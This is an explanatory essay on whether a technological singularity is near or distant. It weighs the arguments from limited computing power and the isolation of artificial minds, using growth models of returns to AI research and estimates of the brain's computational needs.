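# Is a technological singularity near or distant? The arguments from limited computing power and from the isolation of artificial minds

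## What a technological singularity is and why its date is disputed

A technological singularity is a period in which machine intelligence improves so fast, and so far past the human level, that ordinary forecasting fails. Most accounts of how one could begin involve an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) designs better AI and each improvement takes less time than the last. Some people who work on AI expect this within a few years. Others think it is decades away or will never come. Two of their main reasons are that computing power is scarce and that an artificial mind cut off from the world has too little to learn from.

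### The argument from Good to Chalmers

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good worked out the feedback loop. He imagined that people would train a machine much as they bring up a baby, by demonstration and reinforcement and later by talk. They would then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a bigger and more economical one, and science would then advance rapidly. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He based his cost estimate on the size of the human cortex, some ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred branches each, so the question of how much hardware a mind needs was part of the discussion from the start. One of the volume's editors also raised the worry about isolation, writing in a note that human scientists might draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

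The version that people still quote came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones again, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century. Good also expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that prediction has held up much better than the date.

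Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea the name "singularity". John von Neumann had used the word in conversation decades earlier, though apparently about ordinary technical progress. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned partly by extrapolating from computer hardware and partly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tries out solutions on living animals, whereas people can simulate a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would be ahead of us by a comparable margin, and our present models of the world would then no longer apply.

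The philosopher David Chalmers turned all this into an argument that an opponent can attack premise by premise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long there will be AI.
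2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So before too long there will be AI++.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, ban, loss of interest or similar obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make others. Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that the brain seems to be a machine, which people could in principle emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise holds if people can easily extend the method that produces AI. Programmers can extend a learning algorithm by improving it and running it for longer, but brain emulation may not be easy to extend, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

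The third premise causes most of the difficulty. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are a hundred times as capable as at the start. But if the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5, and so on, as in Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, the total gain never passes about 21 per cent. Economists and AI researchers now try to find out which case is closer to the truth by estimating the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

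One can also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers replies that the argument works just as well with a narrower ability, such as programming, provided that better programmers can build better programmers. This reply further assumes that other abilities improve along with programming. If they do not, the ability to write software could grow explosively while medicine and diplomacy stay much as they were. Chalmers regards the strength of these correlations as an open question.

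### What counts as a singularity, and what "near" means

In mathematics, a singularity is often a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, and part of the literature takes that literally. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and computers do the work. Speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, then after three. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed is infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes this kind of speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and expects the laws of physics to rule out the infinite version of either. The dispute over dates does not depend on whether an infinite version is possible, because today's computers are so far from the physical limits that a finite process could still leave humans unable to forecast what follows.

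Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build their own successors. It is a weaker notion than an intelligence explosion because it doesn't require progress to accelerate. Human-level AI is distinct from both. It is only the first step in Chalmers's argument, and a world could have it for a long time without reaching the third. It also need not come first, since Chalmers allows that a system well below human level might start the loop of self-improvement if it were good at improving itself.

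Rapid economic change is not a singularity either. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Neither acceleration required superhuman intelligence. Vinge insisted that such intelligence is the essence of a singularity, and that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. But Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, argues that AI may look godlike within a lifetime even at its present steady pace, and that people living through it might struggle to distinguish this from a singularity.

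"Near" here means within a few years of December 2026, and "distant" means decades away or never. People who consider a singularity distant give different reasons. Some think it is impossible because of a permanent limit. Vinge described one such limit. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, the hardware of the early 1990s was as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress in chips might level off before closing the gap. Others think AI would improve AI, but slowly, because each step would take no less time than the one before. Still others think this self-improvement cannot start until something now missing arrives, perhaps an algorithm or a much larger stock of chips.

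One of these claims can easily be true without the others. A loop could start in 2027 and take forty years to reach AI++, or start in 2070 and take one year. Chalmers, for example, held "late" without the other two. In 2010 he thought that software was the main bottleneck and would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he still put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half. His "before long" means within centuries and his "soon after" means within decades, so someone who accepts his whole argument may still believe that the singularity is distant. An objection that refutes a forecast for 2029 may therefore not refute the argument.

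### How developers make a current model

Both objections concern what goes into building an AI system. Nearly all leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the stages of development. During pre-training, developers feed the network a huge number of examples, mostly text and images from the internet. With text, the network usually has to predict the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

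The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet reliable at carrying out tasks. Developers then refine it, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good result. People may judge the answers, or an automatic procedure called a verifier may check whether they are right, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which has brought large gains in mathematics and coding. Finally, they connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer on which it can run code. A model that pursues a goal through such tools with little supervision is called an agent.

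Compute is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP per second measures speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 FLOP per second, perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. Pre-training uses a great deal of compute. Reinforcement learning and every later use of the model also require it, especially when the model reasons at length. Researchers need more compute to test new ideas, most of which fail.

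Developers use different kinds of data at different stages. Pre-training uses what people have already written, photographed or recorded. Human feedback adds new judgements, and users of a finished product reveal faults that its developers did not foresee. Practice against a verifier requires problems and a way to check the answers, but no human examples of solutions. Developers also use synthetic data, which AI systems produce. In distillation, a common form of this, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation spreads ability cheaply, but it cannot by itself improve the best models because it needs a stronger teacher.

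### The two objections, and three grades of isolation

The objection from limited computing power is that a machine with the abilities of a human mind might need more compute than anyone can soon supply, because chips, power stations and data centres cost a great deal and take years to build. Even if AI researchers as good as human ones appear, they will still have to test their ideas in experiments that need a lot of compute, so a hundred times as many of them, sharing the same chips, might make only a little more progress. This second claim is called the compute bottleneck. The technologist Ramez Naam, whose case Smith summarises on Noahpinion, adds that research has diminishing returns, so faster progress will require exponentially more compute and money. In Chalmers's scheme this is a resource limitation. He grants that most feedback loops in nature peter out for lack of some resource,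 but he expected energy, at least, to last for many generations of AI+.

The isolation argument holds that a mind without a body, a society or contact with the world cannot learn enough to surpass humans. On this view, more thinking does not replace missing experience, so a machine that improves itself in a sealed building will get better only at what it can practise there. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the AI researcher François Chollet have both made similar arguments. In a recent version, *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that general superintelligence would quickly follow. Reed argues that for most kinds of work, the training data consists of writing about the task and contains no record of anyone doing it, as if one tried to teach a program chess from commentary alone. He expects superintelligence to come through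 laborious use of AI across the economy, so his claim is that it will be "slow" and "late", not that it is impossible. His argument also challenges the weak point in Chalmers's, the assumption that other abilities rise along with the one that improves itself.

Each objection has to be judged on its own evidence, because solving either the shortage of chips or the lack of experience would leave the other problem in place.

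Much of the disagreement about "isolated" artificial minds comes from using the word in different senses. In the strictest sense, the system receives no outside data. It has only a learning algorithm and whatever rules or verifier its builders gave it, and must generate everything else, as when a program learns a board game by playing against itself. In a weaker sense, the system has past human data but no new contact, like a model trained on the internet and then run without a network connection. It can draw on recorded experience, including reports of experiments, but it cannot ask a question whose answer nobody wrote down. In the weakest sense, the system has digital contact but cannot act physically. A chatbot with web access, for example, can read today's news, use websites and talk to people, but must persuade or pay someone to run a laboratory test. Evidence that a system can do without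 one kind of contact may reveal little about whether it can do without the others, and an argument about a machine with no data may not apply to one that converses with the public every day.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematical problems that need novel insight among the things AI could not do. By December 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. AI systems now write software, run experiments and do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. In Smith's view, everyone accepts that capabilities are rising fast, but they disagree about whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Smith's summary on Noahpinion gives evidence for both sides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates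 AI systems, guesses that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. But data from OpenAI show AI automating only short stretches of research work, and not yet all of those.

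## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

A standard economic model compares AI's growing ability to do research with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In its simplest form, self-improvement speeds up if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

### The condition for an explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the idea with a toy example. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. Now suppose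 instead that the second doubling takes only three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Later doublings come faster still, and the calculated efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start. Research gets harder in both cases, but the work needed for each doubling triples in the first and grows by only half in the second. Doublings speed up if that work grows by less than a factor of two each time, and slow down if it grows by more.

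The general version adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do, and let *E* be research effort. Then, for some constant *c*,

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *E*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. It equals 1 if doubling their number doubles the speed of progress, and it is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

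While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for *E* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). As *A* rises, growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*, and *r* > 1 is the condition for a software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better algorithms and data alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. In the toy example, *r* was about 0.6 in the case that faded and 1.7 in the case that exploded.

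A feedback loop is therefore not enough for acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* illustrates this with a simple case of reinvestment. If doubling the inputs exactly doubles the outputs (*r* = 1), and a constant share of the outputs is reinvested, the system grows at a constant percentage rate, like a savings account.

The result is sensitive to *r*. If β = 1 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1.2 that factor is about 0.87, so the doubling times (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + ...) add up to about 7.7 months, at which point the model diverges. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 5.8 months. At *r* = 1 they take ten months. At *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, so the first ten take two and a half years, and the model never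 diverges.

Setting β = 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but at *r* = 1.2 it also makes λ equal to 1.2, and economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Eth and Davidson instead fix λ at 1 and let β vary. This changes the pace but not the threshold, which depends only on the ratio of λ to β. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Even so, software that starts with a doubling time of one month improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson guess that the capacity of leading systems currently grows by roughly that much in a year, including the effect of new chips and bigger budgets. So a value of *r* below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but not a very fast year or two.

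### Why no real process reaches infinity

Hardly anyone who uses these models expects infinite efficiency. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives two reasons for treating the infinity as a sign that the model must stop applying before efficiency becomes infinite.

One reason self-improvement fades is that any stock of chips has a best possible software. As *A* approaches that ceiling, further research yields less and less until *r* falls to zero. The practical ceiling may be lower than the one set by physics, because neural networks may fall well short of the best possible use of a chip, and the training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills.

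The other reason is that gains take time to apply. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain took effect the moment somebody found it. In practice, developers have to build the gain into a new system and start using it, and the time this takes is the generation time. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only through infinitely many rounds, so the generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. If they cannot fall below some minimum, growth may still outpace every exponential, but it will not become infinite in a finite time. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, trying out a better method of pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The very short rounds improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of gains soon unless the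 rest improves too.

How much this matters depends on the minimum doubling time. In the example with *r* = 1.2, doublings do not shorten to a day until efficiency has risen more than 20-million-fold, so a minimum of one day would come far too late to keep the process manageable. A minimum of two months, about the length of a pre-training run, would slow the process from the beginning. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain in efficiency could cut the length of a run to a third and leave a tenfold gain for making the system more capable. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, though they regard the question as open.

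*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible course in which progress is exponential at human speed, then accelerates as machines shorten each round of improvement, then settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off. Only the accelerating phase is an explosion in the sense of the growth model. But a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would still fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year.

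### Estimating *r* from the history of software

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work. If software improves at a steady rate while the number of researchers also grows steadily, the extra effort must only be offsetting the extra difficulty. In that case *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. For computer vision, Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

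| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for problems in formal logic | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider the vision figure the most relevant of Epoch's estimates, and it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. They calculated the last row themselves, and it shows how rough such estimates can be. The median class of algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. They divided 28 by 7 to get 4, and they advise readers not to rely on the result.

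Most of these figures measure the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so they leave out new abilities and much of what developers gain by refining a model after pre-training. Eth and Davidson think correcting for each omission could as much as double *r*, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' compute grew throughout the period and may account for some of the progress. They consider a software explosion "at least decently likely" if AI takes over all the research, but say that nobody can be confident either way.

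That seems to be about as much as the evidence supports. The adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move the result from one side of 1 to the other. The underlying data are also weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that counts of papers in one field miss ideas borrowed from other fields, and counts of staff at the leading companies miss what those companies take from universities. Measures of progress are often based on the assumption that software improved at a constant rate. The article finds suggestive evidence that *r* is above 1, but the uncertainty is too wide to rule out values below 1.

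### The sceptical estimates of autumn 2026

By 2026 AI was doing part of the research, so people could try to estimate how strong the loop already was. The estimate also requires *s*, the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Under full automation on fixed hardware, *s* is 1. It is lower while people still do much of the work, and the condition for acceleration becomes *r* × *s* > 1. With *r* = 1.4, the loop fades at *s* = 0.5 and accelerates at *s* = 0.9. A loop that is too weak today may therefore become strong enough as AI does more of the research, even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate.

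In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put provisional numbers on this condition. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, so *r* is about 1. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so for the loop to sustain itself, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, they estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent and rising, which is about 60 per cent of what the loop needs.

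The calculation is fragile and could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scale to tenfold for the whole of development. If tenfold is right and nothing else changes, *r* is about 2 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. At 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18 per cent. In METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say the most uncertain link is the effect of AI's abilities on the pace of algorithmic progress. They do not think the evidence rules out a long and rapid acceleration.

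Ramez Naam is much more pessimistic about the loop. In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, he calculated that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If he measures strength on the same scale as Cunningham and colleagues, the loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it needs, compared with their estimate of about three fifths. The gap may not reflect a deep disagreement, because the loop's strength is a product of several factors, and halving two of them would lower 0.6 to 0.15, which is within Naam's range. Both estimates describe the loop on current data, whereas Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after full automation. Naam is doubtful about that case too, because he thinks improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step, whether humans or AIs do the work.

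Much of Naam's evidence concerns how far AI is from full automation. In OpenAI's records of its own research for the first seven months of 2026, models reached 80 per cent success without help only on tasks that would take a person about fifteen minutes. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, the corresponding figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is three hours. Naam grants that the tasks differ, but he is right that the benchmark makes AI look more independent than it was at OpenAI. This is a good reason to expect full automation later than benchmarks suggest, but a much weaker reason to think that *r* is below 1, because how soon AI takes over the research is a separate question from how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

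Naam's argument about working in parallel bears on *r*. In a follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he reviewed experiments in which many AI agents work on a problem together. Adding agents often gets the work done sooner, but it does much less to help the group solve harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether. In the growth model, this means a low λ. The historical estimates of *r* come from human researchers, who differ in training and taste. If copies of one model repeat each other's work more than people do, their λ is lower, and halving λ cuts an *r* of 1.4 to 0.7. However, the model counts only gains in efficiency, which supply more AI researchers of the same quality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.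 The experiments also cover only the systems Naam looked at, and a better model might divide up a problem in ways that those systems cannot.

According to the summary on Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the last. They fit a model of self-improvement to data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that an intelligence explosion is therefore less likely.

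The conclusion is reasonable, but rising costs do not show that *r* is below 1. If progress is measured in doublings of software efficiency, each doubling takes more work than the last at every finite value of *r*. It takes about 1.4 times as much at *r* = 2, and about 2.7 times as much at *r* = 0.7. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but self-improvement fades only in the second. Money is also an imperfect measure of work. Cunningham and colleagues recommend correcting research budgets for input prices, and note that no ready-made index fits AI, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not.

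Computer chips show how research productivity can fall steeply while *r* is high. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over that period, density doubled about twenty times, or once every two years, while the number of researchers doubled only a little more than four times, which makes *r* about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar values of *r* for the cost of computing, about 7 for hardware in general and 5 for the chips used in AI. If denser chips had somehow supplied the researchers who designed the next ones, the fall in productivity would not have stopped an explosion.

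A value of *r* below 1 would not rule out every kind of intelligence explosion either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* analyses an economy in which advances in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. These feedback loops can accelerate growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower than the one inside the laboratory, so they are more relevant to a distant singularity than to a near one.

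We also can't predict long-run growth from a measurement of *r* today. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether growth diverges depends on the returns over the whole range of *A*, so a value of *r* above or below 1 over a short stretch is only limited evidence about the rest. The sceptical case is strongest if *r* falls early, not far above the human level.

### Walsh's arguments from diminishing returns and limits

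In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) defined a singularity as the point where a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He did not doubt that AI would surpass people, which he expected in thirty or forty years, but he gave several reasons why its intelligence might not grow exponentially.

Walsh observes that AI systems have usually improved quickly at first and then run into great difficulty. He gives an example like Chalmers's, in which each gain is half the size of the one before. If the first redesign makes a machine 50% more intelligent, it will never reach twice its original intelligence. The example correctly shows that endless self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. But the limit comes from the assumption that gains halve, which Walsh doesn't support with any measurement. Returns can diminish less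 sharply. In the growth model with *r* = 0.7, progress keeps slowing but eventually passes every finite level. Returns also diminish at *r* = 1.4, because each doubling takes more work than the last.

He also cites the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Allen argued that the further science goes into a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge each further step requires. This argument, which still has supporters, is a reason to expect a high β. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds that the more agents and compute a laboratory applies to a problem, the more loss and repetition it gets, which is a reason to expect a low λ. If both are right, *r* is lower than optimists think. However, neither argument is quantified, and the historical estimates already include any such brake on the researchers of the time.

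The argument from limits is about where improvement stops. Physical laws limit any machine, and Walsh suggests that complex systems may have limits of their own, much as the size of a primate's brain seems to limit the size of its social group. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to such a limit, but equally little reason to think the limit is far above us. Eth and Davidson give some reasons to expect room for improvement above the human level. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, individuals differ a great deal in ability, and societies still gain from larger populations and more specialised work. These reasons make it unlikely that the limit lies just above the human level, though they don't show how far above it is.

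Walsh's point about computational complexity has the same weakness. Some problems remain out of reach however fast a computer becomes, and some have no general solution. But as Walsh acknowledges, many of these results concern the worst case, and AI mostly relies on approximate methods. People also design AI despite facing the same barriers.

So the arguments from limits show that self-improvement ends somewhere, and the argument from diminishing returns shows that it could fade early. Showing that it will fade early requires either an estimate of *r* or a particular obstacle. Walsh's remaining objections come closer to identifying such an obstacle. He argues that skill at a task differs from skill at improving how one learns the task, and notes that in 2016 better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning. In the model, he is claiming that *s* is close to zero. That was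 a fair description of systems that could only recognise speech or images, but it doesn't fit systems that write and test the code of their successors. He also warns, adapting a remark of Vinge's, that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This objection applies to any model in which AI gains only efficiency, and it raises the same question Naam asks about swarms of agents.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a more specific way for progress to speed up and then fade, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose a training run divides its compute equally between two processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, the run would still need half its original compute, so overall efficiency would only double. Progress could look explosive while AI was improving the first process, then stall until AI learned to improve the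 second. Some components also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of what a chip can deliver can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in choosing a new design for the network.

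## How much computing a human-level mind needs and how much can be built

The growth model assumes that AI researchers exist and estimates how fast they would improve. Whether limited computing power prevents people from building such researchers depends on how much compute a human-level mind needs and how fast the world can add chips and the electricity to run them.

### Three estimates of the brain's computation

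Researchers estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce what the brain's neurons do, because neurons don't do arithmetic that could be counted directly. The simplest method is to count signals. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. Multiplying the number of neurons by the synapses on each, the firing rate, and the operations needed to model one spike at one synapse gives an estimate in FLOP per second.

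The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books popularised the singularity, estimated the brain's computing power in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He assumed 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each, and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He extended the trend in computer hardware and expected machines to match the brain's computing power by about 2020 and its intelligence by about 2030.

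In *The Brain vs Deep Learning* (2015), Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run AI efficiently, arrived at a figure some 50,000 times higher, 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP per second, and concluded that a singularity this century is unlikely. He objected that Kurzweil's method leaves out most of what happens inside a neuron. Neurons receive signals on branching fibres called dendrites, which older models treated as passive cables. By 2013 experimenters had shown that dendrites produce spikes of their own, which help to process what an animal sees. Dettmers therefore modelled each neuron as a small neural network of the kind that recognises images. He called his estimate a lower bound because it omits the proteins and genes that also change how a neuron behaves.

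Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, broke the calculation into its factors in *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"* (2021). The calculation first multiplies 86 billion neurons by 200 time steps a second and 10,000 synapses per neuron, which gives 1.7 × 10^17. This step follows Kurzweil's method but assumes more synapses per neuron. The remaining factor of 6,250 comes from pairing every synapse with each of 250 dendritic branches, and each of five recent moments at the synapse with each of five at the branch.

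Byrnes considers this pairing a mistake. Most synapses are not on any given branch, and a distant branch responds only to their combined effect. A simulation could add up the signals on each branch and pass on the total, so the computation needed would depend on the number of synapses plus the number of branches rather than their product. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of going back over the recent past at every step. Since most synapses are silent at any moment, it could skip most of the remaining computation. Together these changes cut the estimate about 50,000-fold, which happens to bring it back to Kurzweil's figure. Byrnes offers this as a criticism of the 10^21 figure, not as his own estimate.

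The most thorough study is by Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. His range starts so low mainly because he thinks an average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, whereas the other two estimates assume 200 times a second.

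| | Kurzweil | Dettmers | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^11 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Spikes or time steps per second | 200 | 200 | 0.1–1 |
| Operations per synapse each time | 1 | 6,250 | 1–100 |
| Total FLOP per second | 2 × 10^16 | 10^21 | 10^13–10^17 |

Carlsmith argues that a process inside a neuron affects what a person can do only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends, so a model needs to reproduce the signals and can summarise the rest. Most mechanisms other than spiking are also slower or less precise, and modelling a slow process takes few operations per second. This weakens Dettmers's argument about genes and proteins, because he says they respond to demands that last from minutes to hours.

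Other methods give some support to both sides. Carlsmith compared image-recognition software with the part of the brain that handles vision, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's behaviour gives 10^16 to 10^20, and one very detailed network model of a single neuron could imply about 10^21. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second, or about 10^19 with current designs for multiplying numbers. The brain may not work like such a computer, so this isn't a strict ceiling, but Dettmers's "lower bound" is close enough to it to raise doubts.

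Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low figures. Still, his range is better supported than Dettmers's number, which depends on a multiplication that few simulations would need.

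### Why a brain estimate is not a minimum

Carlsmith compares his task to planning a bridge when the only example is an old one across the same river. You can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but someone may find a design that needs fewer. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, likewise treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what human-level AI needs. Dettmers needs a lower bound, because to show that human-level AI is out of reach, he has to show that no other design could manage with much less computation.

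He argues from evolution that brains use so much energy that natural selection must have made them extremely efficient, and he finds it arrogant to expect better algorithms from people who don't yet understand how the brain learns. But selection reduced the calories used by cells that had to grow and repair themselves. There was no selection pressure to reduce the arithmetic a digital computer needs to imitate those cells. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar point about aircraft, which fly without copying the complicated flight of birds. Dettmers grants that this is partly true, and says the hard question is which details can be left out. That is a fair question, but while it remains open, the minimum computing needed is unknown.

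### A childhood compared with a training run

A person takes about thirty years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow up and learn a profession. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second uses about 10^24 FLOP in that time. The total is 10^26 at the top of Carlsmith's range and 10^30 at Dettmers's rate.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 500 times the computing it does while growing up. The ratio falls to five if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP per second, and to one two-thousandth at 10^21. Many leading models take less computing to train than Grok 4, and Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10^26 FLOP.

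If Carlsmith is roughly right, developers already use more compute to train one model than a person's brain uses in growing up. If so, a smaller compute budget than a growing brain's can't be the reason these models don't do everything people do. They may still need more compute, because today's algorithms may get much less out of each operation than the brain does, and they learn from far more examples than any child sees.

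A newborn's brain also has structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animal lives, and the lifetime figure leaves out that process. How much this omission matters depends on what is inherited. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to contain anything like the weights of a large model, but it can specify a learning algorithm, some instincts and a plan for the brain's wiring. Developers therefore need to find a good learning algorithm, which may be very hard, but they may not have to repeat evolution's search.

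If Dettmers is right about how much the brain computes, models that now write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians were trained with less than a thousandth of the computation a brain performs during childhood. This weakens his conclusion, because those skills, at least, do not need a brain's worth of computation. Other skills might, such as moving skilfully through a cluttered room.

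Running a trained mind takes much less computing than training one. The Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts use as a unit of AI compute, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 could do the arithmetic of one human mind. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By Dettmers's estimate, all of that hardware could run only about twenty minds.

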